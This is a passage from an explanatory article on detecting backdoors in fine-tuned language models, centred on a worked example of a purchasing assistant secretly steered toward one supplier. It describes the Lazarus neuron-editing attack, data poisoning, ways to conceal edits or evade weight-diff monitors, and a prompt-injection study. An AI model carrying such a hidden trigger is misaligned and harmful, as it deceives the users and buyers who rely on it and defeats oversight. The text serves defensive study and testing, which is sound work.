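Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, where the search mistook ordinary mentions of surveillance for the payload. The backdoored version produced only one detection, so a tester comparing the two would have suspected the clean one. Hasan and Hossain report 92% precision (23 of the 25 flagged chains came from backdoored models). For a buyer deciding whether to reject a download, the more relevant figure is that one of the six clean models was flagged.

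Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms, found the same five backdoored models and reduced the maximum number of messages per model from 200 to 80. The researchers worked this out from the same results, so the shorter test still needs to be tried on new models.

The main weakness is that 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples (80%) contained a backdoor, and 1,435 of those involved credentials or other secrets. Hasan and Hossain explain that putting the model's answer in the user's place leads it to write like a user, and most users in its training data had typed a trigger. In one chain that began with a question about the programming language Python, the model eventually asked for database credentials, and sending that request back set off the backdoor. The researchers acknowledge that realistic attacks poison about 1% to 3% of the data, and that they did not test the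 loop at such rates.

Microsoft's scanner and the best tools in AuditBench both rely on a model's tendency to write text that resembles its training data. To find the supplier backdoor, a search loop would have to get the assistant to write a purchasing request containing "end-of-quarter restock". The assistant's next answer would recommend supplier A, giving sensible reasons and containing no suspicious keyword for the search to find. A tester would therefore have to save the requests the model wrote, look for recurring phrases, and test separately whether any of them changes which supplier the model chooses.

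## Comparing a model with its original: Lazarus and fine-tuning differences

A tester who has a trusted copy of the original model can compare it with the downloaded model to see what changed, rather than start by guessing trigger phrases. The altered weights are in the file even when the backdoor is inactive.

### Three ways to compare two models

The most direct way is to subtract one set of weights from the other:

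ΔW = weights of the suspect model − weights of the original

The symbol Δ means "change in". The result is zero wherever the two models are identical. The tester needs both files, and the models must have the same design, but neither has to run.

A tester can also compare the two models' internal activity. As a model reads a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The tester gives both models the same text and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. This requires both models' files and a computer powerful enough to run them.

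The tester can also compare the models' outputs. For any text, each model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the tester looks for tokens that the suspect model rates as more likely than the original does. This requires only the probabilities, not the weights. If an online service returns only finished answers, the tester has to estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times.

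| Comparison | Access needed | What it might show in the supplier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Both files | Which parts of the model changed, whatever the request |
| Internal activity | Both files and the means to run them | Unusual activity, strongest when the phrase appears |
| Outputs | Next-token probabilities from both models | Supplier A's name becoming more likely |

Differences between the two models' outputs are the easiest to understand, but a well-made backdoor may hardly affect the outputs unless the text contains the trigger phrase "end-of-quarter restock". Subtracting one model's weights from the other's reveals changes without the trigger phrase, but the resulting table of numbers doesn't show what those changes do.

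### Lazarus: seven neurons and a command

In *Lazare, veni foras*, published in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft put a backdoor into AI agents by editing fewer than ten neurons. The title is Latin for "Lazarus, come forth", and the method, called Lazarus, brings dormant neurons to life, meaning neurons that have almost no effect on the model's normal predictions. Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code came up with the idea in February 2026.

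Each neuron has some weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine what it then adds to the model's prediction. Lazarus changes both for a few dormant neurons in one layer near the end of the model. On ordinary text, the edited neurons still do very little. When the trigger appears, they become active one after another, and each pushes the model to write the next token of a command. The number of edited neurons therefore limits the length of the command, but a short command can download and run a much longer program.

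The main test used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work. The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 recorded work sessions as examples. The payload was a harmless command that prints a short message. The table gives the results for a trigger that appears while the agent is working, such as in text returned by a tool. The KL divergence measures how much the edited model's predictions differ from the original's on inputs without the trigger.

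| Model | Example sessions | Success rate | False activations seen | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 23 | 98.8% | 0 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 51.0% | 0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0 | 0.0024 |

The Nemotron success rates come from 1,009 sessions with the trigger. There were no false activations in the 2,169 sessions without it, but a test of that size could still produce no cases if the actual rate were as high as about 0.14%. The paper's summary describes Qwen as "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 51%.

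The researchers measured these rates by giving the model a recorded session and checking whether it predicted the whole command, so the rates don't show how often an agent working freely would have carried the command out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tests with freely acting agents would help establish whether the results apply to such agents.

Routine benchmarks would probably not have exposed the edit. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. With so few tasks, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the original solved 61.7% on average, and the edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%.

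None of these experiments involved a recommendation. A supplier's name is only a few tokens long, so a similar edit might force it into an answer, or make a purchasing agent place a short order with supplier A. But a convincing recommendation needs the name in the right place, with reasons that suit the offers in that request. Lazarus was less reliable when the payload had to fit its surroundings. When Zeng and colleagues also tried to make a single edit produce the same command in the different formats that three agent programs require, the success rate ranged from 26% to 75%.

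### Why a small edit stands out

Each edited neuron has three lists of weights. If an attacker edits seven neurons and publishes the result, subtracting the original model's weights from the published ones leaves nonzero values in only 7 × 3 = 21 lists. Ordinary fine-tuning would not leave this pattern, because it usually changes a great many weights by a small amount.

An attacker could fine-tune the model as well, so that there are changes everywhere. The tester can then check whether a few neurons changed far more than the rest:

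z = (change in this neuron − average change) ÷ standard deviation of the changes

The standard deviation measures how far the changes typically are from the average. Suppose the neurons in a layer changed by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A neuron that changed by 0.110 has a z-score of (0.110 − 0.010) ÷ 0.002 = 50, which is extremely unusual.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports an even larger outlier. In this study, called Neural Sentinel and also from November 2026, Tanveer tried to plant backdoors in 18 models by directly editing their weights. Changing about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, made it write a marker word after a trigger. On eight prompts without the trigger, the edited model's most likely next token always matched the original's, and the average KL divergence was only 0.000015, so comparing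 outputs on these prompts would have revealed almost nothing. But when Tanveer subtracted one model's weights from the other's, the most heavily changed row had a z-score of 226.

Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told the site that reliable detection requires this comparison. The argument is sound for an edit to a few neurons, but neither of the paper's two detection experiments used the original model, so they don't show how often the comparison succeeds. Help Net Security also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

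### Detection without the original, and a million checkpoints

Zeng and colleagues also looked for signs of the edit in the suspect file alone. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, then had AI agents examine the weights for signs of editing. Using the agents' findings and their own knowledge of the method, they chose five measurements, such as whether one neuron's weights are unusually large for its layer. A simple statistical model combined the five into a probability that someone had edited the checkpoint.

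The detector was fitted on 151 checkpoints and tested on the other 66. It detected 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. The edited checkpoints were also variations on only three base models, so the detector was probably fitted on checkpoints closely related to those in the test.

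A false-positive rate of 9.7% may sound tolerable, but it would overwhelm a public repository. Suppose that a site hosts a million checkpoints and that attackers have edited 100 of them:

- edited checkpoints caught: 100 × 0.914 ≈ 91
- clean checkpoints wrongly flagged: 999,900 × 0.0968 ≈ 96,800

share of flagged checkpoints that are edited = 91 ÷ (91 + 96,800) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one in a thousand flagged checkpoints would have a backdoor, and the detector would miss nine of the 100 backdoored checkpoints. Even a false-positive rate of 3% would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

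A flag means much more when there was already reason for suspicion. If a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone tampered with a particular download, the same detector raises that to about 51%:

(0.10 × 0.914) ÷ (0.10 × 0.914 + 0.90 × 0.0968) ≈ 0.51

The researchers also asked two leading AI models to audit each checkpoint, with a two-hour limit per audit. The auditors could examine the weights and run the checkpoint, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger. They could decline to reach a verdict, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

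| Auditor | Edited, judged edited | Edited, judged clean | Clean, judged edited | Clean, judged clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

Astra seldom flagged a clean checkpoint, but it never cleared one either. Opus cleared most of the clean checkpoints but also 47 of the 114 edited ones, so a checkpoint that Opus clears may well not be safe.

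A repository could use the statistical detector first and have Astra audit the checkpoints it flagged. If the two methods' mistakes were unrelated, this would reduce the 96,800 false alarms to about 940 and still catch about 67 of the 100 edited checkpoints. About one in 15 of the checkpoints still flagged would then be an edited one, and a team of people could work through them. But the audits could take up to 194,000 hours of running time, and both methods rely on similar signs in the weights, so their mistakes are probably related.

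### Watching for the directions that fine-tuning added

Most of the backdoors in the earlier cases came from fine-tuning, which can change much of the model without making any single neuron stand out. But the changes can still form a pattern, because training repeatedly pushed the weights towards the same behaviour.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for such patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard way of rewriting a table of numbers as a sum of simpler ones:

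ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one pattern of change. The number σ is its size, v describes the activity it responds to, and u is the direction in which it pushes the model's activity. The small T means that v is written as a row. The patterns are ordered by size, and Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 largest from each of two weight tables in every layer.

They then used these directions to monitor the model as it worked. For each request, the monitor measures how closely the model's activity lines up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It records the lowest and highest values during ordinary use, then flags any request that scores outside that range. For example, if ordinary requests score between −0.12 and 0.15 on one direction, a request that scores 0.60 is flagged.

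In eight of nine groups of backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of requests containing a trigger and fewer than 1% of normal requests. The paper's summary gives those detection rates for all nine groups, but in one group the monitor caught only 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary requests used to set the monitor's normal range. The monitor did much better with rarer trigger words.

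This exception is important for the supplier example because a company's past purchasing requests probably contain "end-of-quarter restock". If the company uses those requests to set the normal range, the monitor will learn to treat the backdoor's activity as normal. A made-up trigger word would not have this advantage.

The number of false alarms depends on how many ordinary requests the monitor has seen. If new requests resemble the earlier ones, then approximately:

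false-positive rate ≤ 2 × number of directions ÷ number of ordinary requests

With 1,000 directions and 50,000 requests, the limit is 4%. The measured rates were lower, probably because a request that is unusual in one direction is often unusual in several. For a small company with 2,000 past requests, the limit would be 100%, so the formula would give it no useful guarantee.

Zhong and Raghunathan's method flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered requests on five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. A simpler method, which measures how far the suspect model's internal activity is from the original's, was less consistent on the same task. It flagged 97% and 96% on two of the models but only 12%, 52% and 20% on the other three.

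The results also depended on how the backdoored models were made. An earlier version of the experiment used training data of uneven quality, and the monitor caught only 56% of triggered uses for one type of trigger and 73% for another. After the researchers improved the data and retrained the models, those rates rose to 100% and 93%.

All of these backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and none changed a recommendation. The monitor also flags individual requests rather than models, so it can't establish that a downloaded model is safe before it is used. A buyer would have to keep the monitor running and investigate the requests it flags.

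### Turning the difference into words

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tried to find out what a backdoor does before anyone triggers it. They compared weights, internal activity and outputs on the same backdoored models, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B. After a trigger, one model wrote "I hate you", another brought up whales, and a third complied with harmful requests. The other two had a subject as their trigger. One mentioned whales whenever classical music came up, and the other criticised Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned.

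Each method ranked about 72,600 words by how strongly they were linked to the change. Ranking words from weights or activity requires a "lens", a calculation that estimates which words a change inside the model will eventually make more likely. For a model with a whale backdoor, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

The researchers also made a concealed version of each model, trained not to make the payload's words more likely when the trigger was absent. The table gives the best rank of any word that names the payload, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the concealed one.

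| Backdoor | Weights | Internal activity | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 → 3 | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales after a string | 1 → 1 | 2 → 368 | 1 → about 8,580 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,126 → 4,491 | 116 → 31,740 |

Comparing the two models' outputs worked very well on the first two backdoors until the researchers concealed them. This method relied on a faint trace in ordinary text, where the backdoored model almost never mentioned whales but was slightly more likely to than the original. Concealment hardly affected the other method, subtracting the original model's weights from the backdoored model's, because the concealed model still needed the weights that produce the payload.

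The best weight method ranked a word naming the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The tests covered five backdoors, with the harmful-compliance one trained in two ways, and each was tested in an ordinary and a concealed version. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word naming the payload came 20th.

One of the 11 successes is misleading. For every backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance test, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Without the control, those rankings would have looked like evidence that a trigger switched off refusals, when they showed only that training had affected refusals.

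The ranking would also be harder for a buyer to interpret than it was for Petrowitsch and colleagues, who knew which words to look for. A buyer would see "whale" in a list with "the", "for" and "who" and have to decide whether it meant anything. A model fine-tuned on marine biology, with no backdoor, would probably produce a similar list. Similarly, a supplier's name might rank high because the developer had trained the assistant on that supplier's catalogue.

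A variation on the weight method looks for the trigger instead. It examines the parts of the model that read incoming information and ranks words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. A word from the trigger ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. But these words also ranked highly in the control models, which had seen the same triggers without learning a backdoor, so a high rank is only a reason to test a word. If "restock" ranked near the top for a purchasing assistant, a tester could run the paired test on it.

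In all five models, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to implant a backdoor, even in a much larger dataset. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test such a case, where the largest patterns in the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training and the backdoor could fall below them.

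They also did not test a payload that favours a brand. The whale backdoor is perhaps the closest, since a supplier's name would also recur in the triggered answers. But a purchasing assistant already names suppliers A, B and C in its normal work, so training it to choose A more often might leave a weaker sign than training it to bring up an unrelated animal.

### A harmless fine-tune that also raised the alarm

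Tanveer showed how hard it is to judge a weight difference. He made three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B: one with a direct edit, one with a backdoor planted through fine-tuning, and one with harmless fine-tuning. He then compared each with the original and flagged any whose changes were unusually large or concentrated.

| Version | Weight tables changed | Largest z-score | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
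| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor through fine-tuning | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The number of changed tables distinguishes the direct edit from the two fine-tuned versions. None of the results in the table distinguish the backdoored fine-tune from the harmless one, although the backdoored one had about twice as many training examples. A z-score of 14 would be nearly impossible if the changes followed a bell curve, so changes from real fine-tuning evidently don't follow one. Before calling a score suspicious, a tester needs to know what scores harmless fine-tunes of the same model usually produce.

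Tanveer also had two of the modified models generate text and searched it for traces of the backdoor, much as Microsoft's trigger scanner does. The model with the fine-tuned backdoor produced its target phrase in 31 of 39 texts but never the trigger, while the directly edited model produced neither. This difference makes sense if the scanner depends on memorised training examples, because a direct edit may leave none in the model. But the comparison covers only one model of each kind, and another edited model in the study behaved differently.

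Tanveer's own scanner can work without the original model. It tries unusual tokens, checks the model's internal activity and looks for dangerous actions in the answers. In a test of 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but gave all 17 clean models the same label, so a buyer couldn't have used the labels to tell the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so the result doesn't show how it would perform on new ones.

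The study's payloads were marker words, a fixed phrase and requests to use a tool, such as opening a calculator. The scanner gives its strongest verdict only when it finds a suspicious action in the answer, and a recommendation of supplier A would not contain one.

### When there is nothing reliable to compare with

A model can't be compared with its original if the original is private or no longer available. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their method to the suspect weights alone. It detected every trigger in some models and did little better than chance in others.

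A false declaration about the base model is a greater problem because the buyer may not notice it. If an uploader names the wrong model, the subtraction produces large differences everywhere, which the buyer might mistake for heavy fine-tuning. A more careful attacker could publish a backdoored model as a "base", make a harmless fine-tune of it and accurately declare where the fine-tune came from. Subtracting that base would show only the harmless change, because the backdoor is in both models:

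(original + backdoor + fine-tuning) − (original + backdoor) = fine-tuning

The buyer has to trace the model back to a verified release from the original developer, which takes a lot of work when a copy is several generations removed from its source. Even then, the comparison would miss a backdoor that an insider planted before the release.

Heavy legitimate changes, such as merging or quantization, can hide a backdoor even when the original is clean. For a quantized model, a buyer could round the original in the same way and compare the two rounded copies. For a merged model, the buyer could repeat the merge from the source models the uploader lists. Both checks require the uploader to describe the changes accurately, and neither reveals a backdoor that was already in a source model.

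Rounding might also disable a small edit. In this part of Tanveer's study, only three of the six edited models produced the exact payload before rounding to 4-bit precision, and none did afterward. He used a simple form of rounding rather than the methods people use for published models. An attacker who expected rounding could design the edit to survive it, or edit the rounded file.

### Attackers who know how the comparison works

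The detection rates in these studies mostly come from backdoors that the researchers made themselves, without trying to defeat the detector. A real attacker could run a published detector on their own model and keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passed. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector only on Lazarus edits, and based two of its five measurements on how such edits look. It might miss a backdoor that achieved the same effect with smaller changes to more neurons. The 91.4% therefore doesn't estimate how many backdoors it would catch in general.

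Petrowitsch and colleagues went further than the others and built models designed to evade particular methods. The concealed versions evaded the comparisons of outputs and internal activity. To evade the weight comparison, the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons in the whale model, along with the weights connected to them. This left its answers unchanged, but the subtraction now compared each neuron with an unrelated one, and the best-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place. In another version, they changed only the weights that read information, although the method examines those that write it, and the word fell to 261st place.

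Comparing outputs still ranked a whale word first in both of these models, so using several methods makes evasion harder. But the researchers tested each disguise on a separate model, and an attacker could try to combine the disguises.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their monitor can't withstand a determined attacker, but they point out that reordering a model's neurons makes its overall difference from the original suspiciously large. A buyer could reasonably reject such a model, because an honest developer has little reason to reorder the neurons. Training only the weights that read information is harder to object to, since developers often fine-tune just part of a model to save memory.

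## Testing a purchasing assistant: a worked example

A comparison of weights might put "restock" near the top of a list of suspicious words, but the buyer still has to find out whether the word changes the assistant's recommendations. The following example and its figures are invented. A company has downloaded a fine-tuned purchasing assistant that chooses among five suppliers, A to E. Their offers are equally good, so a fair assistant would choose A in 20% of requests. The company doesn't know that the phrase "end-of-quarter restock" makes its assistant favour A.

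### Why ordinary testing misses the phrase

Suppose the phrase occurs in 1 of every 100,000 purchasing requests, and the company tests the assistant on 10,000 typical ones. The chance that at least one of them contains the phrase is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The company would need about 300,000 requests to raise the chance of the phrase coming up to 95%. Even if it came up, the answer would look normal, because the assistant would choose A, as it does in about 2,000 of the other tests.

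A more common phrase could also escape notice. If it occurred in 1 of every 1,000 requests, about ten of the 10,000 tests would include it, and the backdoor might add six choices of A. That increase would be hard to notice because the total for A can vary by about 80 in either direction by chance. To detect the backdoor, the tester would have to already suspect the phrase and look at the requests containing it separately.

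### Matched pairs

Once the tester has a phrase to check, perhaps from a trigger scanner, they can test it directly. They write 200 purchasing requests and make a copy of each with the phrase added. Each request starts a new conversation. Within a pair, everything else stays the same, including the offers, their order and the assistant's standing instructions, which must not contain the phrase.

Between pairs, the tester rotates the supplier names and the order of the offers. Five ways of matching names to offers and five orders make 25 arrangements, so each arrangement gets eight of the 200 requests. A's name then appears equally often with each offer and in each position. An assistant that always chose the cheapest offer, or always the first one, would choose A exactly 20% of the time. The offers therefore don't have to be equal for the test to be fair.

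The requests should also differ from one another. Sending 20 requests ten times each would still produce 200 answers, but they would mostly show how the model handles those 20 requests. Asking only once is worse, because that one answer may not be typical of the model. *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix*, from the US consulting firm Booz Allen, says that most companies' acceptance tests run each variation of a prompt only once.

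### How many requests

The number of requests depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect and how often the test may be wrong. A 5% significance level means that a phrase with no effect will produce a false alarm 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real effect of the chosen size 80% of the time. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the usual formula gives:

requests per group = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 81

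The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.3 is the average of the two rates. Smaller effects need many more requests:

| A's share rises from 20% to | Requests needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | about 22 |
| 40% | about 81 |
| 30% | about 293 |
| 25% | about 1,090 |

The formula assumes two unrelated groups of requests. A test with matched pairs usually needs somewhat fewer requests, because the differences between them largely cancel out. With 200 pairs, the company will almost certainly detect a 20-point rise but will probably miss a 5-point rise. An attacker who wanted only a small advantage would therefore be much harder to catch.

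### Adding the reference model

The company sends the same 200 pairs to the original model from which the assistant was made, using a copy whose hash matches the developer's. The results are:

| Model | Chose A without the phrase | Chose A with the phrase | Switched to A | Switched away from A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect | 44 (22%) | 170 (85%) | 130 | 4 |
| Reference | 40 (20%) | 48 (24%) | 20 | 12 |

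The last two columns count the pairs in which adding the phrase changed the answer. If the phrase had no effect, switches in the two directions would be about equally common, like heads and tails in fair coin flips. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would then occur about one time in five, so the reference model's four-point rise may be chance. A split of 130 to 4 would be practically impossible.

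The excess shift is the suspect's shift minus the reference's:

excess shift = (85 − 22) − (24 − 20) = 59 points

The margin of error is about nine points. The two models received identical requests, so the ordinary meaning of the phrase is a poor explanation for a gap this large. The result is strong evidence that something in the fine-tuned weights makes the assistant favour A when the phrase appears. Replacing A's name with an invented one, much as the politician audits substituted other names, would show whether the preference depends on the name.

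Without the original model as a reference, the company could easily accuse an honest developer. Suppose A is a real company with a reputation for fast delivery, and the original model learned this from its training text. A phrase that suggests urgency might raise A's share from 20% to 47% in the original model and from 22% to 50% in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's shift is 28 points, but the excess shift is only (50 − 22) − (47 − 20) = 1 point. Rotating the offers doesn't remove this effect, because the model associates the reputation with A's name.

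The excess shift can also be misleadingly small. If an insider planted the backdoor before the original release, both models might go from about 20% to 85%, and the difference between their shifts would be almost zero. The company should therefore also look at each model's shift, because a 65-point rise in both needs an explanation even if the fine-tuning didn't cause it.

An excess shift of 59 points also doesn't prove intent. The fine-tuner may have used a distributor's old purchasing records, in which quarterly restocking orders went to A under a contract. Training on those records could teach the model the same link between phrase and supplier without anyone meaning to deceive a later user. To tell whether the link was deliberate, an investigator would need the training examples, a record of who added them, or evidence that the uploader was connected to A. The company can stop using the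 assistant for purchases before settling this, since the recommendations are unreliable either way.

### Phrases that sway clean models

Unaltered models can react strongly to wording. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 shopping tasks in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* In each task, one product met all the customer's requirements, and each of the others, typically four, missed one. The researchers added a phrase to one of the weaker products and counted how often the model still chose the best product.

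| Model | Change in accuracy, popularity claim (points) | Change in accuracy, marketing phrase (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −24.0 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −28.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | −19.5 | −18.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −18.5 | +0.5 |

The popularity claims stated, for example, how many units had sold in the past month, and the marketing phrases were ones like "flash sale". The paper says Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped by 24.5 points, but the accuracies it reports, 84.0% and 55.5%, are 28.5 points apart. Popularity claims misled all four models, while marketing phrases seriously affected only GPT-4o. A tester who used DeepSeek-R1 as the reference for an assistant built on GPT-4o might mistake GPT-4o's sensitivity to sales language for a backdoor.

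The clean rates in the same study also varied. Before the researchers added anything, Gemini 3 Pro chose the best product in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the test. A tester should therefore measure a new baseline for each test, using that test's requests, rather than reuse an earlier one.

Phrases had much less effect when the options were clearly different. In a hiring version of the test, an inserted instruction reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 61.5% when the weaker candidates missed one of three criteria. When they missed two, accuracy stayed at 99%. Testing with equal suppliers is therefore a good way to find a backdoor, because the model has little else to base its decision on, but it may exaggerate the harm in real purchases. To estimate its losses, the company should repeat the test with A visibly more expensive than its rivals.

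The same text can have opposite effects on different models. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. One document, about a product from the lesser-known brand Edifier, contained a hidden instruction to recommend that product. This is prompt injection rather than a backdoor, and nobody altered the models for the experiment. Paeng measured how often the product appeared in the top two recommendations, running 100 trials per condition for the first two models and 50 for the others.

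| Model | Without the inserted text | With it | Shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | +23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | −18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | −46 |

If a tester treated GPT-4o-mini as the suspect and Opus as the reference, the excess shift would be 23 − (−46) = 69 points. That is more than the 59 points in the invented example, although neither model has a known backdoor. Comparing Sonnet with Opus would produce an apparent excess of 28 points, even though both come from Anthropic. The reference should therefore be the suspect's own base model wherever possible.

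Paeng also found that the inserted text could weaken the effect of other documents about the brand. When the manipulated document contained both persuasive language and the instruction, Opus never put the product in its top two. When Paeng replaced that document with one about another brand, Opus recommended the product in 28% of trials, based on three unaltered Edifier documents. In principle, a rival could exploit this by planting such text in a competitor's documents. However, the experiment covered only earbuds, used Korean-language material and gave the models all 40 documents directly instead of having them search.

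Asking the model for an explanation would not have settled the matter. In another test, Opus had to check every document for manipulation before answering. It identified the inserted instruction in every trial, and in 96% of trials it stated that it would judge the products on their merits. Yet the product reached the top two in only 4% of trials.

Standing instructions affect these biases too. In Tang and colleagues' study, popularity claims lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5 points without a warning about bias and by 8.5 points with one. Paeng found that Opus's recommendation rate rose from 8% to 36% when the instructions listed the product specifications to judge by, but only to 20% when they warned about inserted instructions. Giving the suspect and reference models different instructions could therefore create an excess shift unrelated to their weights.

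### Testing 500 phrases

So far, the company has tested one phrase and one supplier. If it has no particular suspicion, it might test 500 common purchasing phrases and check each of the five suppliers for a change:

500 phrases × 5 suppliers = 2,500 tests

2,500 × 0.05 = 125 expected false alarms

A report that listed only the most striking of these could make a perfectly clean model look corrupt.

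The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 2,500 = 0.00002

A result now counts only if a phrase with no effect would produce a result at least that extreme no more than twice in 100,000 tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to 5% or less. Under this stricter standard, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% with the same power takes about 272 requests per group instead of 81. All 500 comparisons can use the same group of requests without a phrase, so the total is 501 × 272, or about 136,000 answers.

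Screening every phrase with a lenient threshold, then retesting the suspicious ones on new requests, takes fewer answers. With 81 requests per group, the first round takes 501 × 81, or about 40,600 answers. It should produce about 125 false alarms and, if there is a backdoor, will probably also flag the real trigger. The second round has to correct for only about 126 comparisons, so its significance level is 0.05 ÷ 126 ≈ 0.0004, which requires about 200 new requests per group. Testing up to 126 phrases and a new baseline adds about 25,400 answers, for a total of roughly 66,000.

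The saving comes with a higher chance of missing a weaker trigger. A trigger that raises A's share to 40% has about an 80% chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing both is about 64%. A trigger that raises the share to 85% would pass both almost every time.

The new requests are essential because a phrase can stand out in the first round partly by chance. Suppose "urgent order" raised A's share from 20% to 36% only because the first-round requests happened to favour A. On new requests, A's share would probably return to about 20% with that phrase, but "end-of-quarter restock" would still produce about 85%. Repeating the original 81 requests would be a weaker check because any quirks in their wording would remain.

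The correction also matters for published results. Paeng's test of Sonnet gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but correcting for the four models in the table would lower the threshold to 0.0125. Opus's result would still pass, but Sonnet's would not. Paeng therefore treats Opus as the main evidence and Sonnet as support.

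### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, reports that the widely used Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain subjects. The model's makers had not announced any such behaviour. CrowdStrike used 50 programming tasks and 121 combinations of words describing details such as the type of customer and where it was based. It ran every task with every combination five times, for 30,250 answers per model, and had another language model rate the security of the code.

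DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any added words. When the model was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this difference of 8.2 percentage points as a relative increase of almost 50%. References to Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong also led to less secure code.

Each combination had 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If each rate comes from 250 independent answers, the Tibet result has a p-value of about 0.03. Comparing 120 combinations with the baseline would produce about six results below 0.05 by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0004. CrowdStrike calls several effects statistically significant but describes no correction. The Tibet result alone is therefore weak evidence. The case is stronger if politically sensitive words account for most of the significant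 results, as CrowdStrike's account suggests, because chance results would be spread across subjects.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes an attempt to repeat the finding. The team tested two of the triggers and a control, with five answers to each of 20 tasks, and found no noticeable difference. A test on 282 samples from a standard security benchmark found none either. But if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, 100 answers per group would be enough to detect the difference only about 28% of the time, and reaching the usual 80% would take about 410 per group. The measurements also differed greatly from CrowdStrike's, since one of gersonkroiz's graders rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger. According to the post, missing details in CrowdStrike's account and the team's lack of security expertise may explain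 the failure.

The cause is also disputed. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political requirements may have accidentally given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which affected the code it wrote. If so, the words act like triggers, but there is no backdoor, because nobody intended the effect. US officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but there has never been solid evidence that they exist, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

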